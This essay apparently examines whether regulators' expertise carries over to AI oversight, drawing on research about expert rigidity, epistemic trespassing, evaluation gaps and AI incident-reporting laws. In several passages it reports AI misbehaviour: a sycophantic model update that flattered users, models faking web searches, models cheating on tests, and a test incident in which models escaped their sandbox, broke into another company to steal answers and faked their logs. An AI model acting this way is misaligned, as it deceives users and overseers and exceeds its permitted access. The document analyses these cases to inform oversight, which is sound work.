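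In a second experiment, a break between attempts helped people who knew little about baseball but not those who knew a lot. Wiley attributes this to experts' knowledge bringing back the same wrong answer whenever the problem reappears. *When two heads are better than one expert* (Wiley and Jolly, 2003) reports that warning people not to use their knowledge didn't help either. Working with a partner may be more useful. In the paper's experiment, pairs in which one person knew baseball and the other did not solved 8 of 10 misleading puzzles, while pairs with similar knowledge solved about 6. Each partner in the mixed pairs supplied about half of the correct answers, so the novice had not taken over. But there were only seven pairs of each kind, and the mixed pairs' advantage over pairs of two knowledgeable people could be due to chance.

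Bilalić and colleagues object that studies like Wiley's reveal little about whether experts are inflexible, because someone who knows baseball is not an expert at word puzzles. The objection is fair for experts working in their own field, but a regulator who moves to AI has left that field, so Wiley's design is more relevant here. However, Wiley designed the puzzles to mislead people who knew baseball, and nobody knows how often regulators meet similarly misleading problems in a new field.

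*Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) cites a 1991 study of accounting, which is closer to regulation. Expert accountants were less likely than novices to correctly apply a tax law that disallowed certain standard business deductions. But experts often still do better overall. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, expert players had more trouble than novices adapting to the deeper changes, but still beat the novices. In one well-known study, waitresses and bartenders did worse than other people at judging the angle of the water in a tilted glass, but that finding may be wrong, because a more controlled repetition found that people used to handling liquids did better.

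### Unclear cases look like one's own specialty

Sometimes several explanations fit a case and none is a familiar solution. Hashem, Chi and Friedman (2003), in *Medical errors as a result of specialization*, gave 32 physicians from four branches of internal medicine four patient cases each. The physicians thought of more diagnoses within their own specialty than outside it, and considered those diagnoses more probable. The researchers describe them as trying to "pull" cases toward their specialty.

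Physicians who move to a new setting may be misled partly by lessons that were correct where they learned them. Suppose a symptom is three times as common in people with heart disease as in other patients. At a heart clinic where 40 percent of patients have heart disease, two out of three patients with the symptom will have it. On a general ward where 10 percent have heart disease, only one in four will. A cardiologist who moves to the ward and still assumes the clinic's odds will diagnose heart disease too often, even though the symptom is just as informative there.

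Regulators also learn from selected cases. A fraud investigator mostly investigates firms that somebody already suspects, and so may see concealment where an accident investigator would see carelessness. Anyone using the three-question test to check whether a cue still predicts the outcome in a new field also has to ask how common that outcome is there, which nobody may have measured if the field is young.

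Specialists' tendency to favor diagnoses from their own field can harm patients. *The gaps in specialists' diagnoses* cites evidence that specialists who practice outside their area diagnose less efficiently than generalists and give lower-quality care, even after adjustment for how ill the patients are. The comparison doesn't show how much of this comes from that tendency and how much from lack of knowledge, but either would matter to an agency that puts a specialist in a generalist's job.

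### Feeling expert

People who feel knowledgeable may not notice where their knowledge ends. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning studied overclaiming, or claiming to know things that don't exist. They asked people to rate their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms, including three invented ones, such as "pre-rated stocks." People who rated their general knowledge higher also claimed to know more about the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew about finance.

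Showing off does not seem to explain this, because warning people that some of the terms were fictitious did not weaken the pattern. Another experiment tested whether feeling expert causes the claims by giving some people an easy geography quiz and others a hard one. Those who took the easy quiz, and so felt better informed, claimed to be familiar with more places that don't exist, according to MindBlog's *Overclaiming* (2015).

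It is less clear that people carry this feeling into a new field. In the same research, people who rated their knowledge of biology highly overclaimed about biology in particular. A bank examiner might therefore overclaim about banking but remain modest about AI. The risk is greater when the new work uses the same terms as the old. Bank examiners have worked with "models" and "validation" for years, and may think they know what an AI developer means by those words.

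Other evidence suggests that feeling like an expert in one area can affect decisions in another. Scientific American's *Why Too Much Experience Can Backfire* describes an experiment in which a general trivia quiz made some people feel like experts. When they then learned that an investment they had chosen had done badly, they were less willing than others to switch to a different fund, although the quiz had nothing to do with investing. The article reports the same reluctance to accept bad news among experienced physicians after the FDA warned in 2006 about some uses of drug-coated stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy even in a person's own field, so it deserves even less weight when it may come from another field.

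### Entrenchment

In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, the management scholar Erik Dane (2010) tries to explain why some experts become rigid and others don't. He uses the term cognitive entrenchment for high stability in a person's schemas, the networks of facts, concepts and relationships that organize what they know about a field. An expert's schemas are larger and more connected than a novice's, which makes them quick to use but hard to revise, since changing one belief means changing many others.

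Dane argues that experts are less likely to become entrenched if their work keeps changing, which makes them revise their schemas, or if they give some attention to matters outside their field, which exposes them to other ways of thinking. An agency could therefore expect more flexibility from a supervisor who has worked through several new laws and new kinds of product than from one who has applied the same manual for twenty years.

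The evidence for this theory is indirect. European CEO's *Why expertise can lead to bad decision-making* reports a 2016 study in which boards with many experts were more likely to damage their company's chances. John Almandoz, one of the researchers, attributes this to entrenchment. But we can't tell from a company's results how its directors were thinking, and experts on a board might also do harm by deferring to one another.

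If Dane is right, agencies face a trade-off, because the stable environments in which people develop reliable intuitions also give them the least reason to revise their schemas. The grain inspector works in nearly ideal conditions for becoming skilled at grain, but those conditions are perhaps the worst for moving to another field.

### Ballantyne's argument about trespassing

So far the evidence concerns how experts in fact go wrong. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne asks what they ought to believe once they realize that a question lies partly outside their field. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, begins with the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later insisted, against the medical evidence, that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne calls such people epistemic trespassers. His argument runs roughly as follows:

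1. Some questions are "hybridized," which means that answering them reliably takes evidence or skills from two or more fields.
2. An expert in only one of those fields lacks some of the evidence, some of the skills, or both.
3. Forming a judgment without them is not a reliable or responsible way to answer the question.
4. An expert who recognizes this therefore has reason to be less confident, unless there is a good defense for judging anyway.
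5. Good defenses are rare.
6. Such experts should therefore usually learn the other field or confine their confident answers to narrower questions within their own.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that good defenses are rare, and Ballantyne considers three that an expert might offer. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, but dismissing a field usually takes knowledge of it. The second is that the evidence from the expert's own field already settles the matter, but then it is odd that informed people are still arguing. The third is that the expert's skills transfer.

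Ballantyne answers this last defense with the same research on transfer that shows limits to what regulators can carry over. Even an expert whose skills do transfer lacks the other field's evidence, and general strategies, such as looking for alternative explanations, require background knowledge. A newcomer also has no track record in the field, so it is sensible to ask for a demonstration, just as one would ask to hear a classically trained pianist who claimed to be able to play jazz without having studied it.

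The argument has an important exception. Ballantyne gives the example of a mechanic who has two reliable tests for an engine fault, one quick and one slow, and can reasonably ignore the slow test after running the quick one. An outsider's methods may likewise be enough on their own. A statistician who finds that a drug trial's totals don't add up can be confident that something is wrong without knowing any pharmacology. Ballantyne replies that someone who knows a question is hybridized has reason to doubt that one field's methods are enough. This reply applies to the question of whether the drug works, but not to the narrower question of whether the totals add up.

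Ballantyne leaves open how far an expert's confidence should fall. He objects only to holding a confident opinion about a question in another field, not to investigating it. Regulators can't always keep investigating without reaching a conclusion, because an application may have a deadline and refusing to decide is itself a decision. For them, the argument supports acting with less certainty and getting help. Ballantyne suggests working with someone from the other field who can test one's answer.

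A regulator new to a technical field could have excellent analytical skills and still consult the wrong engineer. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that experts who pass judgment outside their own field have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow. But they argue that this does not justify those experts unless they also know how and to whom to defer.

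### Questions that belong to no field

Ballantyne's examples mostly involve experts who move into a field where others are already expert. Suppose an agency instead has to judge whether an AI model will cause serious damage if it runs for a month with little supervision. Computer scientists, security specialists, psychologists and accident investigators all know something relevant, but none has a long record of such predictions and their outcomes.

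Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* criticizes Ballantyne for not settling who assigns a question to a particular group of people. This matters here because whoever works on a new question first can easily seem to own it. Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough evidence and skill to answer a field's questions reliably or responsibly. If the evidence does not yet exist, a person can spend years on the month-long AI model without becoming an expert by this definition.

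The argument still applies to a question on which no one is a true insider, but it gives both regulators and AI engineers a reason to be less confident, and no reason to prefer either group's judgment. An agency therefore can't use it to dismiss regulators as outsiders. The lack of true insiders also doesn't justify regulators in trusting their own intuitions.

Dividing the question helps more, because some of its parts belong to established fields. Whether the testers ran the model often enough is largely a matter of statistics, and whether it could break out of a test network is a matter of computer security. Ballantyne also allows experts to make conditional claims. A former drug reviewer could say with confidence that if the test measures what the developer believes it does, the result is still too uncertain to justify release, and leave others to judge whether the test does measure that.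 But nobody has a track record of combining the answers into an overall judgment.

A question that seems to have no owner may also have one the newcomer has never heard of. People who know little about a subject tend not to realize how little they know, so a regulator's sense that a question is entirely new is weak evidence that it is.

Noahpinion also complains that Ballantyne neglects the possible benefits of trespassing. *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive-Search Processes, and Creativity*, which examines 230 solutions from a science contest platform, provides some evidence of them. Among people who searched in a focused way, those whose expertise lay further from the problem tended to produce more creative solutions. But a contest can discard outsiders' bad ideas with almost no loss. An agency can get the same benefit if it treats a newcomer's ideas as proposals, but not if the newcomer has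 the authority to act on all of them.

### Adaptive experts

Not all experts become rigid. In 1986 the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts, who carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately, from adaptive experts, who understand why a procedure works and can change it when conditions change. Hatano had studied abacus masters, who become very fast by practicing a fixed procedure. In drug review, a routine expert might know that every application needs a control group, while an adaptive expert would know what the control group is for and could look for another way to serve that purpose when a control group is impossible.

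In the chess experiments, grandmasters saw the familiar win first, like everyone else, but still found the shorter one. Bilalić and colleagues attribute this flexibility to richer knowledge of chess, and conclude that the way to avoid inflexibility is to acquire more expertise. But knowledge of chess would be of little help to someone who had just switched to another game. Regulators new to AI would likewise have to learn a great deal about it to gain the same flexibility, and that takes time.

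Experienced regulators may notice anomalies in their own field but miss them in a new one, because they learned what is normal only in the first. This weakens another reason for hope, Klein's view that real experts notice when a case fits no known pattern. If that ability carries over, experienced regulators should be less exposed to all these errors.

Research on memory shows how closely experts' perception depends on familiar patterns. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than novices do, but Wiley cites a study in which they were slightly worse than novices at recalling pieces placed at random. Expert radiologists remember X-rays with unusual features better than novices do, but are noticeably worse at recognizing normal ones they have seen before. Their attention has evidently become specialized for the abnormalities that matter in X-rays, and nothing in these results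 suggests that experts are better at spotting oddities in general.

The way a person responds to something odd may carry over to a new field better than the ability to notice it. Ballantyne describes a 1991 study by the psychologist Samuel Wineburg, who asked historians and high school students to explain events at the Battle of Lexington from fragmentary and conflicting documents. The historians considered who had written each document and what the writer wanted, while the students relied on their own experience. Specialists in American history did best because they knew the period, but historians of other places and periods still did better than the students because their habit of questioning sources had carried over. The historians were all still doing history, so the study shows transfer only between fairly similar tasks.

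A drug reviewer who joins an AI agency may bring the habit of asking for the raw records before accepting an explanation for a strange result. But this habit helps only when the reviewer notices that a result is strange. Some results would alarm an engineer but look normal to the reviewer, who will have no reason to ask about them.

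## What AI oversight lets its practitioners learn

A test result that looks normal to a former drug reviewer may alarm an AI engineer. The engineer's alarm deserves attention only if similar results have preceded trouble before and the engineer found out about it. For the worst things AI might do, a skeptic can argue that nobody has had the chance to learn this:

1. People develop trustworthy intuitions about a kind of event only if some signs predict it and they get feedback from which to learn those signs.
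2. Frontier models offer few signs known to predict rare and severe harms, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills hundreds of people.
3. The people who oversee these models get almost no feedback on their judgments about such harms.
4. Therefore nobody, whether regulator or engineer, yet has trustworthy intuitions about them.

Kahneman and Klein argue that people develop reliable intuition from experience only when their work gives them both reliable signs and feedback. If they are right, anyone who claims that AI oversight builds such intuition has to show that overseers get both. They often do for everyday harms.

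### Everyday harms

Overseers of AI can check some of their judgments within minutes. A tester who suspects a security flaw in a program that a model wrote can try to exploit it, and one who doubts a model's answer about tax law can look up the law. Someone who does this thousands of times and tracks the results is well placed to learn which answers to distrust.

Feedback on a model's general manner can also come quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, but some of its expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead anyway and completed the rollout on a Friday.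 By Sunday the mistake was clear, and on Monday the company began to withdraw the update.

In this case the testers' intuition was a better guide than the numbers. They had spent a lot of time with successive models and could soon see how users reacted, so they had a chance to develop skill. But they had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The account also comes from OpenAI, which was explaining a launch that went wrong. We can't say how reliable the testers' intuition is without knowing how often they have the same feeling about updates that turn out fine.

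The users' feedback was plentiful but misleading, because people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI had used these ratings to train the update and used similar ratings to help evaluate it in trials, so flattery could improve the update's score in both. The New York physician who spread typhoid had a similar problem, because his method produced the evidence in its favor.

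Counts of reported harms are hard to learn from too. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They consider these counts severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires reports only of very serious events. The counts may have risen because AI has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because journalists pay more attention.

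Often nobody is looking for the harm an AI system causes. Williams and Scurrell report that fewer than half of organizations actively monitor the AI systems they use, and that only 9 percent of AI-based health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after release. Some common harms also build up slowly. If a lonely teenager becomes dependent on a chatbot over several months, it is hard to tell what the chatbot contributed, much as no single doctor could tell that Vioxx was causing heart attacks.

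### Whether tests predict behavior after release

Evaluation results are the main cues available before a model's release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" and concludes that current tests do not reliably show what models can do or how they tend to behave. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models that had scored well on tests still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

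One reason for the gap is that test scores don't reflect how often each situation arises, as *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1 percent of questions about self-harm and 1 percent of questions about explosives. If users ask 100,000 questions a day about self-harm and 100 about explosives, the model will give 1,000 harmful answers a day about self-harm and one about explosives, despite identical scores. Average scores can also hide failures among novices and minority groups, according to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026).

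Developers' efforts to score well can make a test less informative. One remedy is to keep the questions secret. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a computer simulation of developers, customers and regulators. Secret questions narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. The paper presents the simulation as a source of hypotheses, which is sensible because its design includes a mismatch between tests and customers' needs.

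The most direct evidence comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026). OpenAI researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted how many replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. The researchers used these counts to forecast the newer model's behavior after release, then compared the forecasts with how it actually behaved. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

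For kinds of misbehavior that became at least 1.5 times more or less common in the new model, the researchers' forecasts got the direction of change right 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For that content, the forecasts were right 92 percent of the time and the standard tests 54 percent, so a regulator relying on the tests would have done little better than chance.

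Predicting the size of the change was harder. Most forecasts were within two to five times the true rate. The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking," in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the true rate was 35.2. For that model, their forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming it would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated setting and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix.

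An outside regulator would have less data to work with. When the researchers replaced OpenAI's private data with a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better only 64 percent of the time. The study also measured misbehavior rather than injury or financial loss, and OpenAI was assessing its own method. Still, the results give good reason to think that tests can be valid cues for common behavior when they resemble real use. Standard tests may do worse partly because models often recognize them as tests.

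### Rare and severe harms

Even a very large test can miss a rare failure. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a one in ten chance of including such a failure. A billion real conversations would include about a hundred. By the rule of three, a million conversations without a failure rule out only rates above about three in a million.

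Aviation regulators face the same problem with crashes and partly solve it by studying near misses. AI has begun to produce near misses too. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills in an environment without internet access and had turned off some of their safeguards. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part and that some had faked parts of their activity logs.

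In hindsight there were warnings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had reported a few months earlier that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests, and OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. But to learn how much cheating on a test should worry them, overseers need more than this one case. They need records of many models, including those that cheated and never did anything worse. Such records are becoming possible, because Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Within a few years, some people may develop trustworthy intuitions about which models are likely to break out of a test.

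Overseers will still find it much harder to judge which breakouts could lead to a catastrophe. Aviation investigators know which near misses matter because they have seen crashes with the same causes. No AI breakout has yet killed hundreds of people, so nobody can compare breakouts that lead to disaster with those that don't. The skeptic's argument therefore seems right about catastrophes, but less right about the smaller failures that might precede them.

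The argument is about intuition and does not rule out explicit analysis. An AI engineer can ask which safeguards would all have to fail before a model could reach the power grid, much as aviation engineers calculate how faults in parts combine. But the analysis depends on how often each safeguard fails and whether they fail together, and a model trying to get past them may find a weakness they all share.

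### Lessons that go out of date

Overseers also have little time to learn about any one model. OpenAI's study covered four releases in about seven months. Hirtle and Lopez estimate that a bank examiner's findings remain useful for six to twelve quarters, and in that time an AI developer may replace its main model several times.

Some of what overseers learn about one model still holds for the next. For 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior in Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4's rate was within a factor of 1.5 of its predecessor's. For the other 11, the old model's rate would have been a less accurate guide. New models can also misbehave in new ways. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1.

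What an overseer learns about a model can go out of date even while the model stays the same. The rates of most kinds of misbehavior varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next. People may have started using the model for different things, and OpenAI also changed its standing instructions to the model, so the study can't separate the causes. Whatever the cause, a rate measured in the first month may be wrong by the third. The Council on Foreign Relations' objection to one-time certification therefore applies to an overseer's knowledge too.

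### Incident reports and audits

Governments have started to require the kind of feedback that other regulators take for granted. California was the first American state to do so, with SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma." If lawmakers act before they understand the risks, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, the public may come to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

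| Law | What developers must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and assess catastrophic risks every quarter | Enforced from January 2027 |
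| Illinois's SB 315 | Report critical safety incidents and undergo an independent audit every year | In force from January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| The European Union's AI Act | Report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models to the European AI Office without undue delay | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

The three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, as Arnold and Llerena note. It covers four kinds of event:

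- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means that a model contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

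Only the last can happen without actual harm. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, and an official of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena were less certain, because nobody outside OpenAI knew enough to say whether the models had been deceptive or how much the episode raised the risk of catastrophe. They object that the law requires a report only after these facts are established, even though the report is supposed to reveal them.

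The definition may change. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law at first, asked the state to strengthen it after the attack. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules in September and revived parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024. The European definition of a serious incident already has a lower threshold and includes a single death or serious damage to property, however the model contributed. Arnold and Llerena add that European officials can share what they learn with other countries that sign confidentiality agreements, so American regulators might benefit from European reports.

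Under current law, readers of the American reports will learn mainly about disasters, which everyone will have heard of anyway. An aviation regulator who received reports of crashes but not of near misses would be in the same position. Californian reports will also be short. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer need not explain how it discovered the problem or whether there had been earlier warnings, which are the details an overseer would most need to recognize the next case.

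Few people will read even these reports in full. They are exempt from California's public records law, though the state may pass them to lawmakers, the governor, other agencies and the federal government. Everyone else will see only a yearly summary that combines the incidents and leaves out names. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If it lists no incidents, readers will not know whether nothing serious happened, whether serious events fell outside the definition, or whether developers failed to report them. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

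More detailed reports would still not give overseers two things they need in order to learn from experience. An overseer who reads about 20 models that deceived their developers also needs to know about the models that showed the same early signs and caused no trouble. Overseers can also use an incident to correct their judgment only if they had judged that model beforehand, and California's law does not require officials to record what they expected.

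California's quarterly summaries come closer to meeting the first need, because large developers must describe any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, even when nothing has gone wrong. But the developers write the summaries themselves, and the law sets no minimum standards for the assessments.

Practitioners could learn more from the Illinois audits. No other state yet requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). An auditor who returns to the same company can see whether it fixed last year's problems, as a bank examiner can. This gives auditors good feedback on their judgments about whether a developer keeps its promises, but weaker feedback on whether those promises prevent harm. Ball and colleagues could test whether inspectors' findings predicted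 recalls because they had data on 4,767 inspections, whereas ten years of Illinois audits will produce only 100 audits if the law covers ten developers.

### Forecasters who underestimated AI

The skeptic may be wrong to insist on feedback from the field itself. Some people forecast well on many subjects, and a regulator with generally sound judgment might do the same with AI. Superforecasters, who have exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments mostly on politics and economics, provide a measured test of this idea.

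In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity's survival, and included shorter-term questions that it could score within a few years. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports the scores. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. For example, an AI achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of that happening by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6 percent.

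The writer Benjamin Todd found the same pattern in October 2026, when he scored a year and a half of forecasts in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it." Superforecasters and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts underestimated progress by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had passed that rate by July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32 percent by the end of 2026. By September it was 94 percent.

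Superforecasters' general judgment is far better documented than that of most regulators, yet they consistently underestimated AI progress by a wide margin. They often base their forecasts on past rates of change, which works well in politics but probably made them too cautious about AI. A regulator used to industries where new products take years to develop may make the same mistake. An agency that plans for the pace of progress its most sensible staff consider realistic is therefore likely to be late.

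These results are much weaker evidence of who can judge danger. The forecasters were predicting test scores and revenue, and someone can foresee that models will improve quickly without knowing whether they will hurt anyone. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the short-term questions was not clearly related to how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Neither exercise tested whether people can find a flaw in a company's evidence or work out why an incident happened, which regulators have practiced.

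The AI experts' advantage may also be smaller than it looks. Most of the AI questions depended on how fast AI progressed, so their outcomes were linked, like those of 300 bank loans that all survive because of one housing boom. Anyone who tended to expect rapid progress would have scored well on nearly all of them. Someone who simply assumed that everything would happen sooner than the experts said would probably have beaten them, even without being able to read AI evaluations.

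## Regulatory judgments that carry over to AI

Regulators have far more practice at judging evidence, companies and past failures than at forecasting technology. A drug reviewer who badly underestimates how fast AI will improve may still notice that 12 patients are unaccounted for in a trial. The table lists four such judgments that could be useful in AI oversight.

| Judgment | Cue | Field that taught it | AI counterpart |
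|---|---|---|---|
| Appraising an applicant's evidence | The reported results differ from the planned ones | Drug review | A developer reports only some of its tests, or changes what counts as passing |
| Reading an organisation | Managers welcome or punish bad news | Nuclear power, aviation, banking | A worrying test result arrives shortly before a release date |
| Investigating incidents | Several small failures came before the large one | Aviation | A model breaks out of a test, and its logs show what it did |
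| Supervising continuously | A firm can't explain how it became comfortable with a risk | Banking | Developers' staff answer questions between releases as well as before them |

Some of the four judgments do better than others on the three-question test. The questions are whether a cue is present in the new field, how well it predicts outcomes there, and what feedback it is based on.

### Appraising an applicant's evidence

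Suppose a company tests a useless drug and measures ten unrelated outcomes. Each has a 5 percent chance of looking like a success by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 percent. A company that could choose its main result afterwards could often make a useless drug look effective. Drug regulators therefore make companies name the primary endpoint, the outcome that decides whether a trial succeeds, before seeing any results. Reviewers also ask what happened to patients who dropped out and whether the company ran other trials.

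For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and looked for the same trials in medical journals.

| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Journal article agreed | Journal article presented it as positive | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
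| Positive | 38 | 37 | (same as agreeing) | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 successes in 51 trials (94 percent), while the FDA saw 38 in 74 (51 percent). In the 11 trials that journals presented as positive, contrary to the FDA's view, the drug had failed on the primary endpoint. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and the other two gave more prominence to a more favorable one.

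The drugs still worked better than a placebo, but by less than it appeared from the journal articles. The average effect was 0.41 standard deviations in the articles and 0.31 in the FDA's complete data. The typical patient on one of these drugs did better than about 66 percent of placebo patients according to the articles, and about 62 percent according to the FDA data. The effect was larger in the articles for all 12 drugs, by between 11 and 69 percent.

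The FDA's reviewers did not need better instincts than the doctors, because companies had to register in advance every trial they meant to use in an application, state how they would analyze it, and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians then analyzed themselves. Turner and colleagues took the FDA's view of each trial as the standard, so their comparison can't show how often the reviewers were wrong. It does show that the procedure exposes selective reporting, which even a clever reader of the journals could not have corrected for.

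Reviewers also get unusually good feedback on this part of their job. They may wait years to learn that a drug was dangerous, but if they suspect that a company has switched endpoints, they can check the original plan the same afternoon.

#### The same task at an AI developer

People who evaluate AI already do similar work. In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The fear is that a model able to do researchers' jobs could greatly speed up the development of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. On the crucial question, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to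 the tools around it.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the answers were less uniform, with five of the 16 at first giving some answer other than "unlikely." Anthropic contacted those five, and four then agreed that the model fell short. The fifth never answered the question directly. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

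A drug reviewer would recognize the problem with the missing answer, because a trial can look better than it was if the company assumes that patients who dropped out were doing well. The follow-up has a similar flaw, because Anthropic had no reason to ask the other 11 employees whether they had misread the question, so the number of worrying answers could only go down. METR considered this a minor problem, and nothing in the summaries it received suggested that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees.

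METR was more concerned about the answer options. The most reassuring one was a chance of less than 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 1 percent and one who thought it was 49 percent would have ticked the same box. Employees also read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the heading above the crucial question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see." METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample and an option for a chance below 1 percent.

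METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A drug reviewer might have handled this differently, because the law requires a company to prove its case and the reviewer can send back a weak application. An AI agency would have to decide who bears the burden of proof before a former drug reviewer could know what to do about a sound conclusion that a company has supported poorly.

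METR took on a harder question in October. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers whether its models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The argument is a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely, and that precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment.

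Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also thought the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. The next model may not be limited enough to give the same reassurance. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

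When a trial finds no difference between a new drug and a placebo, drug reviewers ask whether the trial could have detected one. If an established drug in the same trial also failed to beat the placebo, the trial couldn't have detected a real effect, so its result doesn't show whether the new drug works. The equivalent for AI would be to give a model a known fault and see whether the developer's methods find it.

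Like the FDA's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues had more information than the public. Examples that Anthropic left out of the published report led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, though it did neither.

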